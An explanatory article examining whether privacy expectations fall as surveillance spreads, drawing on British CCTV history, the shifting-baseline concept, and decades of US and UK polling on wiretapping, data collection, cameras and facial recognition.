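# Shifting privacy expectations and the normalization of surveillance

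## What a privacy expectation is and what it would mean for it to drift

A privacy expectation is a belief about who will observe a person or hold information about them, or who has the right to. These beliefs change as technology changes. Many privacy scholars and campaigners worry that they change mostly in one direction, with people getting used to a level of surveillance that they or their parents would once have resisted. This process is usually called normalization. It also matters legally in the United States, where courts decide whether police conduct counts as a search partly by asking whether the person had a "reasonable expectation of privacy".

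Street cameras in Britain went from rare to common in about fifteen years. Police forces had used closed-circuit television (CCTV) since 1956, at first to help a single officer run a set of traffic lights, and by 1969 fourteen forces had a total of 67 cameras (Williams 2003, *Police Surveillance and the Emergence of CCTV in the 1960's*). Sending the pictures to a control room cost too much for police to use the cameras for general surveillance of the public. Bournemouth put a camera on its seafront in 1985. In December 1988, a member of parliament asked whether other towns would follow Wolverhampton's scheme, and the minister John Patten named similar schemes in only three places, Southampton, Bournemouth and King's Lynn, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard 1988).

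King's Lynn began with seven fixed surveillance cameras in an industrial park that suffered many burglaries. In 1992 the project grew to 32 cameras to deal with crime in car parks. To protect privacy, it used only stationary cameras at first. Other parts of the town then asked to join, and nobody had planned such a large system, according to The Moscow Times' *The New Long Lens of the Law*. Elsewhere, the civil liberties group Liberty warned the district of Scotswood against extending cameras to housing estates while no law licensed or regulated their use, The Independent reported in the 1990s, and politicians from all parties joined a call for regulation.

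The cameras spread anyway, with government funding. Between 1994 and 1999 the Home Office gave over £50 million to some 700 new systems, then made another £153 million available (Webster 2004, *The Diffusion, Regulation and Governance of Closed-Circuit Television in the UK*). In Webster's 1999 national survey, 86 percent of local authorities had cameras in public places, about 21,000 in all, and 64 percent intended to extend their systems. No national legislation on CCTV accompanied this growth. A decade later, the Huddersfield Examiner (2009) reported matter-of-factly that an estimated 4.2 million cameras observed Britons every day.

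### Predicting and permitting

It is easier to establish that the cameras spread than what happened to people's expectations, partly because the word "expect" has two senses. A descriptive expectation is what a person predicts will happen to their information or movements. A normative expectation is what they think others are entitled to do with them. Someone may be quite sure that a weather app logs their location and still think it has no right to. Conversely, a shopper may think a store is entitled to film its aisles but wrongly assume it has no cameras.

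Descriptive expectations should change when the facts do. A resident of a British town who did not expect to be on camera in 1985 but did in 1999 had learned that cameras were now common, without giving up any claim to privacy. If normalization meant only this, it would be neither surprising nor worrying. It becomes worrying if people's normative expectations also change because surveillance has become common.

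People easily slide from one sense of "expectation" to the other. *Online Privacy and Overfishing* (2024), by security technologist Bruce Schneier and computer scientist Barath Raghavan, describes how Microsoft caught state-backed hackers using its generative AI tools, which suggested that it had been watching its users. Some people in the security community objected to calling this "spying", arguing that the word is unfair because cloud providers obviously monitor their customers and everyone expects it. But "spying" implies a wrong, and whether Microsoft wronged its users does not depend on whether they expected the monitoring. The argument works only if people permit whatever they can foresee.

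Schneier and Raghavan treat this argument as a symptom of falling expectations, and it may be one. But their essay conflates the two senses of expectation. They write that everyone, ordinary users included, now expects that what they do with modern technology "isn't private", which describes a prediction, but they fear the loss of a standard. Evidence that people predict less privacy is not by itself evidence that they have lowered their standard for it.

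### Approval, habituation and resignation

A person who walks under a camera without looking up may approve of it, be habituated to it, or be resigned to it, and an observer can't tell which from this behavior alone. Approval is a judgment that the practice is acceptable or good. Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly, and it can happen with or without approval. Resignation means putting up with a practice one dislikes because resistance seems useless.

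The British record contains at least two of them. Webster reports that the public was very supportive of cameras, citing perception surveys and a prevailing view that people with nothing to hide had nothing to fear. That is approval, though some of the surveys were by the Home Office, which was the cameras' main funder and had a stake in the answer. David Skinns, a criminologist at the University of Huddersfield, told the Examiner that "whether we like it or not, we are stuck" with the growth of CCTV, and that the task was therefore to make it accountable. This is close to resignation, which did not stop Skinns from arguing for regulation.

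In *Surveillance Normalization*, Sundquist (2023) distinguishes habituation from approval in warning that Americans might become "habituated, and even favorably disposed" to government surveillance after the tracking and testing of the COVID-19 pandemic. People who approve of a camera would vote to keep it, while people who have merely stopped noticing it may object as soon as something draws their attention to it, such as a leak or a new use of the footage. Resigned people would take a way out if offered one. A policy that treats all three responses as consent will be right only about the people who approve.

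### The shifting baseline

The best-known account of how a standard could fall without anyone deciding to lower it comes from fisheries science. In a short 1995 paper, the biologist Daniel Pauly described what he called the shifting baseline syndrome. A baseline is the state of affairs against which someone judges a change. Pauly observed that each generation of fisheries scientists took as its baseline the stocks it found at the start of its careers, and measured later losses from there. By the time the next generation arrived, the stocks had shrunk further, and the newcomers took the smaller stocks as normal. If a stock loses a fifth of its fish over each career, no scientist sees a loss greater than 20 percent, yet after five successive careers only about a third of the fish remain. This concerned Pauly because scientists use the baseline to decide how much fishing is too much. He later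 extended the idea beyond fish, to the way each generation sizes up "the world and society around it".

A columnist in The Tech, the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2010 that students were more relaxed about personal information than their elders because they had grown up with almost no privacy. Schneier and Raghavan made a fuller version of this argument in 2024. They write that people once controlled their own computers, and software ran without a network. Most programs then became always online and began reporting back to the company, and each new cohort of users took the arrangement it grew up with as the starting point. They write that security experts like themselves also see as normal whatever was commonplace when their careers began.

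Schneier and Raghavan also take their remedy for privacy from fisheries, where scientists stopped comparing each decade with the one before, worked out what a healthy ecosystem would look like, and gave regulators catch limits to match. The analogy is weaker here, because a biologist can estimate how many cod a sea must hold for the population to survive, but no comparable calculation gives the amount of privacy a society needs. A fixed baseline for privacy would therefore be a political and moral choice, however well informed.

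Threema, a Swiss company that sells a private messaging app and so has a commercial interest in the subject, raised a different objection. Generations overlap, and many people now online remember life before the internet. If the baseline were set in youth, concern about online privacy should rise fairly steadily with age, and in Threema's view it does not. The company prefers the idea of "landscape amnesia", in which each person adapts to small changes as they come. For example, a resident may think a neighborhood has hardly changed in ten years, though a visitor returning after that time barely recognizes it.

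Ecologists allow that a baseline can shift within one life or across generations. Sarah Papworth and colleagues, in *Evidence for Shifting Baseline Syndrome in Conservation* (2009), distinguished generational amnesia, in which the young never learn what the old knew, from personal amnesia, in which people forget their own past experience. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* also allows for both kinds of shift.

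The two kinds of drift would look different in surveys. If people keep the privacy baseline of their youth, older respondents should be stricter than younger ones, each birth cohort should hold steady as it ages, and the national average should fall only as the young replace the old. A repeated cross-section, which asks a new sample the same question each time, can reveal that pattern if it records age. If individuals drift, people of every age should loosen their standards together, and a panel, which surveys the same people more than once, should show their answers changing.

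### When to diagnose a shifted baseline

According to Papworth and colleagues, an ecologist can diagnose shifting baseline syndrome only if conditions have actually changed and differences in what people perceive match that change. Suppose older villagers remember more sparrows than the young believe there ever were. The young have a shifted baseline if bird counts confirm that sparrows declined, but if the counts stayed level, the older villagers are being nostalgic.

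The pattern is common where researchers have looked for it. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* covers 77 measures of how people perceive environmental change. One age group held a higher baseline in 64 of them, and in 55 of those it was the older group. An age gap alone doesn't establish the syndrome, because old people can misremember in a consistent direction. *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009), Imperial College London's announcement of the work by Papworth's group, also cautions that memory distorts past conditions and that nothing replaces independent long-term monitoring.

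For privacy, the first condition is easy to meet with street cameras, because Webster and others counted them. It is harder to meet online. Threema points out that nobody can measure how much privacy has been lost in the way that biologists measure a fish population, although one can count pieces of the loss, such as how many companies collect a given kind of data. The second condition is harder still. A young villager who thinks sparrows were always rare is wrong about the past, but a young person who sees nothing objectionable in a street camera may know the past well and hold a different standard. For privacy, the pattern that would match the change is lower standards among people who have lived with more surveillance. To find it, researchers need to know what people thought at the time, and a survey from 1975 is better evidence of that than anyone's recollection of 1975.

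### The claim and its rivals

With these distinctions in place, the claim that surveillance becomes normal breaks into four steps:

1. A practice of surveillance spreads.
2. People get used to it.
3. Their expectations of privacy fall, including their view of what others are entitled to do.
4. The limit they would set on the next practice falls too.

Each step needs its own evidence, and the later ones need more of it. The third is easy to confuse with its harmless version, in which people only update their predictions. The fourth makes the process cumulative and extends it beyond the practice that people have got used to. Sundquist, for example, warns that acceptance of health surveillance will carry over to the policing of racialized communities. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), by Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan, makes the same kind of argument about small losses that the law ignores. Even in ecology,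 the corresponding step long went without a direct test. Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) described *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* as the first empirical study of how shifted baselines affect public perceptions, and they noted how little evidence existed for the syndrome itself.

The same calm has three other possible explanations. People may have reasonably concluded that a technology does less harm than they feared. They may be resigned, in which case disapproval should persist in surveys while protest dies away. Or most people may never have minded, and the early controversy may have come from a vocal minority. British surveillance cameras fit this last explanation better than the story that people resisted and then gave in would suggest, since Webster traces the "nothing to hide" view to a 1994 Home Office document, when the great expansion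 of cameras had only begun.

Google Street View in Germany shows how hard it can be to choose between these readings. The service, which publishes photographs of streets and houses, set off a heated public debate before its 2010 launch there, and more than 244,000 residents asked Google to remove images of their homes (DW, *Privacy concerns*, 2010). Google later stopped updating its German pictures. It returned with new ones in 2023, and 91 percent of German respondents in its own survey rated Street View positively, according to 9to5Google (2023).

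This could be a lowered standard, or it could equally be learning, helped by safeguards. Hamburg's data protection commissioner agreed rules for the return that preserved the right to object (HmbBfDI, 2024). Residents can still have their homes blurred without giving a reason, although Google has required proof of address since July 2026 (Landesbeauftragte für den Datenschutz Sachsen-Anhalt, *Neuerungen bei Google Street View*, 2026). There may also have been little change. The 244,000 requests of 2010 came from cities with nearly 8.5 million households, so at most about 3 percent of households asked for removal, even at the height of the dispute. The other 97 percent may have approved, not cared, or not known that they could object. Nobody asked Germans the 2023 question in 2010, so the two figures cannot show a trend.

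## Wiretapping and data collection in surveys since the 1970s

Since the 1970s, American pollsters have repeatedly asked the public about wiretapping and government monitoring. Most of their questions concern normative expectations, such as whether the government should have the right to do something. If living with surveillance lowers people's standards, their answers should become more permissive over time.

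### How to read a trend

Measuring a trend requires asking the same question at two or more dates. New wording can by itself change the answers, so the General Social Survey, which NORC at the University of Chicago has run since 1972, has a policy of repeating its questions exactly. The survey's *Changes in Question Wording, Response Categories, and Format* lists the exceptions, some deliberate and some accidental.

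The samples must also be comparable. People who sign up for an online panel may differ from people whom an interviewer visits at home, and some people answer questions differently on a screen than they do with an interviewer. If 20 percent of a population approve of something, random samples of 1,500 will usually put the figure between 18 and 22 percent, so a two-point change between surveys may be due to chance.

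Real change in attitudes has three possible sources. An age effect is a change that people go through as they get older, whatever the year. A period effect moves people of all ages at once, as a terrorist attack might. A generation effect, or cohort effect, arises when people keep the views they formed in youth, so the average shifts as older people die and younger ones reach adulthood. Researchers can't separate age from generation with a single survey, because a 70-year-old and a 25-year-old differ in both. Repeated surveys help, since researchers can follow people born in the same years from one survey to the next. But they still can't fully separate the three effects, because a person's age is always the survey year minus the year of birth.

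Generational replacement can shift national approval of wiretapping even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 20 percent of an older group and 40 percent of a younger group approve, and the older group makes up 70 percent of adults. Overall approval is then 0.70 × 20 + 0.30 × 40 = 26 percent. Some decades later, the younger group makes up 70 percent of adults, and approval is 0.30 × 20 + 0.70 × 40 = 34 percent. The eight-point rise equals the gap between the groups (20 points) times the change in their shares of the population (0.40). Replacement therefore produces large changes only when the gap is wide and the groups' shares have had a long time to shift.

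*Trends in Public Attitudes about Civil Liberties, 1972-2014* (Smith, Son and Schapiro 2015) averaged Americans' support for letting five controversial groups, including communists and opponents of religion, give speeches, teach in colleges and have their books in public libraries. This average rose from 53.5 percent in 1976 to 70.2 percent in 2014. Adults under 35 were typically 25 to 35 points more tolerant of most of these groups than those over 65, and Smith and colleagues call cohort turnover a major factor in the rise. The age gap in tolerance of racists was only 11 or 12 points and had nearly vanished by 2014, and tolerance of them barely grew. These questions concern speech rather than privacy, but they show that younger generations have not become less supportive of every civil liberty.

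### The General Social Survey on wiretapping

In 1974 the General Social Survey began asking: "Everything considered, would you say that you approve or disapprove of wiretapping?" The Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Attitudes toward wiretapping* lists fourteen readings up to 1994. Approval was 16 percent in 1974 and 1975, and 18 or 19 percent from 1977 to 1983. It then ranged from 20 to 26 percent until 1993, peaking in 1989, and fell to 18 percent in 1994. Disapproval never dropped below 69 percent.

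Public approval of wiretapping rose ten points in the fifteen years to 1989, then fell eight points in the next five. The rise alone would have suggested that the public was slowly getting used to wiretaps. Generational replacement cannot explain the fall. With a 20-point gap between generations, as in the example above, an eight-point change would require 40 percent of the population to turn over, which takes decades. Events or passing moods must have changed people's minds in both directions. Chance must also have contributed, since the 1989 figure is at least four points above the readings on either side of it.

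Concern about privacy grew over much the same years. *Ctrl-Shift* (Goetzen, Dooley and Redmiles, 2021) reviews the older polls and cites the privacy scholar Alan Westin, who found that 64 percent of Americans were concerned about threats to their privacy in 1978 and 84 percent in 1995. Westin linked the early rise to revelations such as Watergate. Concern is a weaker measure than approval for judging whether standards have fallen, because people can worry more when surveillance increases even if the limit they would set stays the same or loosens.

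The Sourcebook's table ends in 1994, before most Americans were online and before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Later surveys asked about narrower practices and usually mentioned a reason for the surveillance in the question.

### When wording outweighs decades

In the same year that the General Social Survey found 16 percent approval, a Harris poll found that 63 percent of Americans supported federal wiretapping and 28 percent opposed it, according to Marist Poll's *Time Machine*, a history of opinion on surveillance. The two polls differed by 47 points, while the General Social Survey's figure never moved more than ten points in twenty years.

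Marist Poll does not print Harris's question, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. One plausible cause is that the word "wiretapping" alone let people imagine anyone tapping anyone. In 1974 that could easily have meant the Watergate burglars, whom police had caught bugging the offices of the president's opponents. "Federal wiretapping" may have brought to mind an FBI agent listening to a gangster. Some caution is warranted because the Marist page gives two different figures, 45 and 54 percent, for the same 2007 poll, but only a very large error could account for a 47-point gap.

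Thirty years later, pollsters tested the effect of wording directly. In late 2005 the press revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, had been listening to some Americans' international calls without warrants. CBS News and The New York Times split their poll sample in two. Approval was 53 percent in the half told that President Bush called the program necessary to reduce the threat of terrorism, and 46 percent in the half given no justification. Gallup's *Where Do Americans Stand on the Wiretapping Issue?* compared this result with six other polls from early 2006, in which support ranged from 47 to 56 percent, and concluded that wording made a difference but not a large one.

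Six earlier poll questions on surveillance all mentioned both suspected terrorists and the lack of a warrant, so they differed mostly in details. After Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents in June 2013 showing that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans, polls taken within days of each other disagreed about which side had the majority. iMediaEthics' *Why 3 Polls on NSA Snooping Produce Wildly Contradictory Results* reported that the Pew Research Center found the public in favor by 15 points, while Gallup found it opposed by 16 and CBS by 20. Pew's question described secret court orders and an effort to investigate terrorism. Gallup asked about federal efforts to "compile telephone call logs and Internet communications", and 37 percent approved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Republicans oppose, Democrats support NSA surveillance, poll says*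 (2013).

Pew then ran an experiment, which it described in Pew Research Center's *Government Surveillance* (2013). In July it asked 2,002 adults whether they would favor or oppose a government data collection program, and it randomly varied four parts of the description:

- whether the government collected the content of messages or only data about them, such as times and phone numbers
- whether it monitored calls or emails
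- whether the question mentioned court approval
- whether the question mentioned anti-terrorism efforts

Mentioning court approval raised support by 12 points, and mentioning terrorism raised it by 9. It made no difference whether the program covered calls or emails. Only 16 percent favored a program described as collecting content, with no mention of courts or terrorism, while 41 percent favored one described as collecting only data, with both mentioned. Republicans and Democrats responded similarly to the changes in wording, as did people of different ages.

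Even the most popular version of the program described in Pew's experiment had more opponents than supporters. Yet in a separate Pew survey at about the same time, 50 percent approved and 44 percent disapproved of the government's collection of phone and internet data. Pew pointed to verb tense as a possible explanation, since the experiment asked about something the government might do and the other survey about something it was already doing. If Pew was right, some people will accept an existing program that they would have rejected as a proposal, as would be expected if surveillance were becoming normalized. The two surveys also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

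Such differences make it easy to find a trend that isn't there. In January 2006, 51 percent of Americans found it acceptable for the NSA to listen to terrorism suspects' international calls without court approval, and in June 2013, 56 percent accepted its tracking of phone records under secret court orders. A Washington Monthly blogger (2013) warned against reading this as growing support, because the 2013 question included court approval. That question also described a program covering millions of people, which probably lowered support. The increase is also doubtful because Gallup's review lists the 2006 question a second time, from a poll of January 23 to 26, with a figure of 56 percent.

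Gallup's own questions about phone records suggest the opposite trend. The Society Pages (2006) quoted a May 2006 poll in which 43 percent approved of a government database of the numbers Americans dialed. In 2013, 37 percent approved of compiling call logs and internet communications. Support for NSA surveillance rose by five points or fell by six over the same seven years, depending on which pair of polls is used.

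### Security surveillance after September 11

Support for giving up civil liberties rose sharply after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then returned to about its earlier level, according to a review by Goetzen and colleagues. Marist Poll cites an April 1995 survey in which 58 percent of Americans called it excessive to increase surveillance to prevent terrorism. In September 2001, 78 percent supported more surveillance of the internet, but the questions differ, so the exact size of the change is unknown. In 2006, 57 percent favored renewing the Patriot Act, which had widened the government's wiretapping powers, but 75 percent said that wiretaps should still require court orders.

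A few questions stayed the same or nearly the same over the following years. In July 2002, 45 percent of Americans said the government should be able to monitor everyone's online activity if officials said this might prevent attacks, and 47 percent said it should not. Pew Research Center's *Majority Views NSA Phone Tracking as Acceptable Anti-terror Tactic* (2013) reports that when Pew asked again, in the week of Snowden's first leaks, 45 percent said yes and 52 percent said no. Support was unchanged after eleven years in which email had become routine and the government's powers over it had grown.

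The General Social Survey's *tapphone* question asks whether the authorities should have the right to tap people's phone conversations if the government suspects that a terrorist act is about to happen. Among respondents who chose an answer, 54 percent said yes in 2006 and 51 percent in 2016. (These and the following percentages from the survey are unweighted.) Snowden's disclosures came between the two surveys, and any effect they had on this question was small by 2016.

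Two other questions, both from the 2016 General Social Survey, show how much more power people grant the government when a question supplies a reason. The *emonitor* item gave no reason, and 32 percent thought the government should have the right to monitor emails and other information exchanged online. The *givinfusa* item opened by mentioning national security, and 49 percent thought the government should have the right to collect information about anyone in America without their knowledge, which is, if anything, the broader power.

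The General Social Survey asked about email monitoring again in 2024, in an item named *emonitor1*, and 25 percent said yes, seven points fewer than in 2016. The two figures are not directly comparable. The new question adds "social media content" and speaks of "personal" information, both of which make the monitoring sound more intrusive. Many more people also declined to choose, 138 in 2024 against 16 in 2016, and some respondents now answered on the web. Including those who could not choose in the total lowers the 2024 figure to 22 percent. Support for cameras in public places, which the survey asked about in identical words in both years, hardly changed, from 65 to 63 percent. The safe conclusion is that acceptance of email monitoring did not rise.

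The Associated Press and NORC have polled Americans about warrantless surveillance since 2011 through their joint center, AP-NORC. *Opposition to U.S. government surveillance grows* (AP-NORC, 2021) reports that in August 2021, fewer than three in ten adults accepted the government analyzing internet activity without a warrant to watch for threats. Most Americans had opposed warrantless monitoring of citizens' calls and emails throughout the decade, and opposition to such monitoring abroad had grown. By March 2023, support for every kind of communications monitoring the center asked about was lower than in 2011 (AP-NORC, 2023). The share who thought it was sometimes necessary to sacrifice rights and freedoms to fight terrorism had fallen from 64 percent to about half.

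This decline is hard to reconcile with a public growing used to surveillance, but it does not necessarily mean that Americans came to value privacy more. Terrorism had become somewhat less urgent by 2021, when AP-NORC found more anxiety about misinformation and cyberattacks, and people will accept less surveillance to protect them from a danger that worries them less.

The latest polls come from YouGov, which surveys members of an opt-in online panel. *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (YouGov, 2026) found that in June 2026, 59 percent of Americans called the collection and analysis of their phone and internet data an unnecessary intrusion, and 20 percent called it justified. A year earlier, YouGov (2025) had found 56 and 24 percent. The share saying that the government goes too far rose from 43 to 48 percent. Each poll has a margin of error of about four points, so a change of less than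 about six points between them could be due to chance, and all of these changes are smaller than that.

Answers to one YouGov question did change by more than that. The share of people who said they would sacrifice more personal privacy if it meant less crime and terrorism was 35 percent in March 2017, 42 percent in 2025 and 34 percent in 2026. The first two readings alone would have suggested that the public was slowly becoming more willing to give up privacy.

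### Companies, control and what people predict

Questions about companies have a shorter record. Pew asked Americans about data collection in 2019 and again in 2023, when it surveyed more than 5,000 adults. In both years, about 80 percent were concerned about how companies use personal data. Concern about the government's use of data rose from 64 to 71 percent, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Data Privacy* (2023). The share who said they understood little or nothing of what companies do with their data rose from 59 to 67 percent, and the share who said the same of privacy laws rose from 63 to 72 percent.

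The share of Americans who felt they had little or no control over the data companies collect, however, fell from 81 percent in 2019 (Abril, 2019, *Americans to Companies*) to 73 percent in 2023. 9to5Mac (2023) described the shares as having "ticked down", with vast majorities still feeling powerless. If resignation had been deepening, this share should have risen. In 2023, 72 percent favored more regulation of what companies may do with customers' data, about the same as in 2019, including majorities in both parties.

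Pew's most recent question on personal data is new, so its results do not extend this series. In February 2026, 71 percent of adults expected the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3 percent expected the opposite, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). These answers describe what people think will happen rather than what they think should happen. Another survey, covered that spring in Route Fifty's *Data privacy emerges as a ‘core American value,’ expert says* (2026), found that 74 percent worried about the personal data that government holds. At the time, federal agencies were pressing states to hand over residents' records.

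In YouGov's 2026 poll, 53 percent of people thought the government was monitoring citizens' phone calls, and 24 percent thought it was monitoring their own. Only 5 percent said such monitoring was always acceptable, while 61 percent would allow it when the person was under investigation for a crime and 24 percent would never allow it. Answers about text messages, emails and location data were similar. These answers suggest that people have come to expect surveillance without becoming more willing to accept it.

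### Government and health data in the pandemic

Surveillance for public health grew suddenly in 2020, which gave researchers a chance to see whether people who got used to one kind of data collection would accept others. Goetzen and colleagues compared answers from 6,676 Americans in June 2019, May and June 2020, and June 2021. The 2019 answers came from Pew. For the later years they put the same four questions, in the same words, to fresh samples from Cint, a commercial survey panel. Respondents judged whether it was acceptable for:

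- the government to collect data about all Americans to assess who might be a terrorist threat
- DNA testing companies to share customers' genetic data with police to help solve crimes
- a fitness app to share users' data with researchers studying heart disease
- a social media company to scan posts for signs of depression, so that it could offer people help

Between 2019 and 2021, acceptance of the two government uses fell and acceptance of the two health uses rose. Goetzen and colleagues report the changes as odds ratios, where the odds are the share who accept a practice divided by the share who don't. The odds ratio was 0.68 for terrorism data, 0.81 for police use of DNA, 1.25 for fitness data and 2.04 for depression monitoring. If half the public had accepted each practice in 2019, acceptance in 2021 would have been about 40 percent for terrorism data, 45 percent for DNA, 55 percent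 for fitness data and 67 percent for depression monitoring.

Sundquist warned that Americans who got used to health tracking would go on to accept other government surveillance. The data here do not support that, at least for the first fifteen months of the pandemic, when people became more open to surveillance for health purposes and less open to it for policing.

The study has a serious weakness, which Goetzen and colleagues acknowledge. The panel changed between 2019 and 2020, when most of the movement occurred. From 2020 to 2021, when both samples came from Cint, answers to none of the four questions changed significantly. The statistical models control for age, race, education, gender and party, but not for whatever leads a person to join one panel rather than another. The change of panel could explain the opposite movements on government and health if Cint's respondents were more at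 ease with apps and more wary of the state than Pew's, though not if they were simply more suspicious overall.

### Age gaps point both ways

Younger Americans are stricter about government surveillance than older Americans, the opposite of what we would expect if privacy standards were slipping from one generation to the next. In 2013 Pew found that 45 percent of adults under 30 put personal privacy ahead of investigating terrorism, compared with 27 percent of those 50 and over. Its 2023 survey found that older adults were much more willing to let police track phones, break into them or require companies to hand over private messages during a criminal investigation. AP-NORC found the same year that support for Snowden's leaks was higher among younger people.

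Older Americans object more than younger ones to companies' use of personal data, as the theory predicts. In 2023, 56 percent of Americans aged 50 and over objected to social media companies analyzing users' activity on their sites to personalize content, compared with 41 percent of those under 50. For smart speakers that learn to recognize voices, the figures were 49 and 40 percent.

These surveys cannot show whether the young will keep their views. If they do, the public will gradually become stricter toward the police and more lenient toward companies as younger generations replace older ones. The change would be modest. With the turnover in the example above, a 15-point age gap on personalized content would lower objection to it by six points over several decades.

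A result in YouGov's 2025 poll is closer to what Pauly described for fisheries. Among Americans aged 45 and over, 87 percent said that government surveillance had increased in the past 25 years, compared with 67 percent of younger adults. The oldest members of the younger group were about 19 in 2000, so the group had little or no adult memory of the starting point. This is some evidence that younger people perceive less change, though their answers on policing suggest that it has not made them more permissive toward the state.

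### Events and the party in power

Much of the movement in these polls depends on who is president. Republicans and Democrats have swapped places on government surveillance more than once.

| Poll | President | What respondents endorsed | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2006 (Pew Research Center) | Bush, Republican | The NSA may listen to terrorism suspects without court approval | 75% | 36% |
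| June 2013 (Pew Research Center) | Obama, Democrat | The NSA may track phone records under secret court orders | 52% | 64% |
| March 2023 (AP-NORC) | Biden, Democrat | Fighting terrorism sometimes requires sacrificing rights | 44% | 55% |
| May–June 2025 (YouGov) | Trump, Republican | Collecting Americans' phone and internet data is justified | 36% | 21% |

The questions differ from row to row, so the columns do not show a trend. The parties can still be compared within each row, because both were asked the same question. Democrats probably did not become more favorable to the NSA in 2013 only because the question mentioned courts, since Pew's wording experiment that July found that both parties reacted to such changes in much the same way. The national average rose by only five points between 2006 and 2013, concealing a 23-point fall among Republicans and a 28-point rise among Democrats.

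The gap between the parties was small in 2013, however. In The Monkey Cage's *Partisanship in Everything* (2013), the political scientist John Sides attributed this to leaders of both parties supporting the program and voters following them. In a poll a week later by Pew Research Center (2013) and USA Today, the gap was somewhat wider, with 58 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans approving of the data collection.

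The parties swapped positions again after Joe Biden succeeded Donald Trump in January 2021. Goetzen and colleagues found that Republicans were more willing than Democrats to accept data collection on terrorism in 2019 and 2020, but less willing in 2021. The 2020 and 2021 samples came from the same panel, so this result avoids the weakness in the rest of their study. Two months later, AP-NORC found that 74 percent of Republicans and 62 percent of Democrats opposed warrantless monitoring of phone calls within the United States. Republicans also account for most of the rise in concern about government data in Pew's surveys. The share of Republicans who were concerned rose from 63 percent in 2019 to 77 percent in 2023, while the share of Democrats did not change significantly.

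Many of these respondents were evidently judging who would conduct the surveillance as well as the practice itself. Their support can rise or fall within months without any change in how much surveillance they have experienced. Partisan loyalty has limits, though. In 2025, 74 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of surveillance, but only 36 percent called the mass collection of phone and internet data justified.

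## Cameras, facial recognition and license plate readers in repeated polls

Most people who answered polls about wiretaps and data collection had never knowingly encountered either, because both happen out of sight. Street cameras, by contrast, are in plain view. If living with surveillance makes people accept it, support for street cameras, facial recognition and license plate readers should rise in the years after each is introduced, and the oldest of the three should be the most widely accepted.

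### Street cameras before and after

The most direct test comes from Britain, where the criminologists Martin Gill and Angela Spriggs evaluated 13 CCTV projects for the Home Office, in settings that included town centers, car parks and housing areas. *Assessing the Impact of CCTV* (2005) reports surveys of residents in many of these places, taken before the cameras went up and again once they were running. Support for the cameras started high and fell in most areas, but it stayed above 70 percent in all but one.

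Support for the cameras should have held steady or risen if people were simply getting used to them. Its decline more likely reflects disappointment. Residents had expected the cameras to cut crime, and after installation fewer of them believed this. Their doubts had some basis, since crime fell by a statistically significant amount, relative to comparison areas, in only two of the schemes. People who knew about the cameras also worried more about crime than those who did not.

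The surveys covered too short a period to rule out slower habituation. But they show that most residents approved of the cameras before living under them, so exposure cannot have produced that approval.

Approval also depended on how pollsters asked. In the 1990s, British surveys often reported that more than 90 percent of the public backed town center cameras. Jason Ditton, a criminologist who studied the Glasgow scheme, suspected that the questionnaires were producing much of this support, so he varied the questions that came before the main one. About nine in ten people were in favor after questions that emphasized the good cameras might do, but only a little over half were after questions that emphasized the drawbacks.

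Earlier questions in a poll can change how people answer later ones, which survey researchers call a question-order effect. A town could record a 30-point rise in support for surveillance between two polls without anyone changing their mind, if the second poll asked about muggings first. Establishing a trend therefore requires keeping the surrounding questions the same as well as repeating the question word for word.

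In the United States, support for public cameras in the General Social Survey stayed level between 2016 and 2024, while doorbell cameras became common.

### Facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with a database of known faces. Some police forces use a live version that scans everyone who walks past a camera and alerts officers when a face seems to match one on a watchlist.

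In June 2019, 59 percent of Americans told Pew that it was acceptable for police to use facial recognition to assess security threats in public spaces. In November 2021, 46 percent told Pew that widespread police use would be a good idea for society, 27 percent called it a bad idea and the rest were unsure. Either of two changes in wording could account for the gap between 59 and 46 percent, since the 2021 question named no purpose and described the use as widespread.

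Similar figures from two British polls don't establish that support for police facial recognition held steady. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, found in 2019 that about seven in ten adults accepted police use of the technology in criminal investigations. In 2026 the polling company Opinium found that 70 percent of Londoners supported some police use, according to Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*. Because the polls asked different questions of different populations, support could have risen or fallen considerably in the seven years between them.

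Two later surveys are easier to compare because they share some questions. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, surveyed the public in 2022 and 2024. Across the uses of AI that both surveys covered, people saw about as much benefit in 2024 as in 2022 but were more concerned. The share who said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62 to 72 percent. In 2024, 39 percent of the public were concerned about police facial recognition, compared with 57 percent of Black respondents and 52 percent of Asian respondents. A national average can therefore understate concern among the groups with most reason to fear a false match.

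The results of the 2026 London poll could support opposite headlines. Face Int, which sells facial verification and so has an interest in public opinion of the technology, commissioned the poll. Besides the 70 percent who backed some police use, Jaffer reports that 72 percent wanted the public to have a say in how police use the technology, two-thirds worried that errors could lead to the arrest of innocent people, 62 percent were concerned about how face images would be stored, and half saw a risk of racial bias. More than half said police should use it only where there was a clear public benefit and strong safeguards.

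Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch responded that the vast majority opposed being treated "like guinea pigs". A police spokesperson could have replied that seven in ten supported the force. Most of these Londoners approve with conditions, which a yes-or-no figure leaves out.

When the poll came out, it was in doubt whether one condition, a clear benefit, was being met. The British Transport Police began a trial of live facial recognition at Victoria Underground station in February 2026, due to run until November. After six months, no alert had led to a confirmed match. Officers had made 13 arrests during the deployments, but none followed from a facial match. The force said it had deliberately set a high threshold for alerts to avoid misidentifying people. If Londoners react as residents did in the areas Gill and Spriggs studied, support will slip when the promised benefit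 fails to appear. Asking the poll's questions again now would test that prediction.

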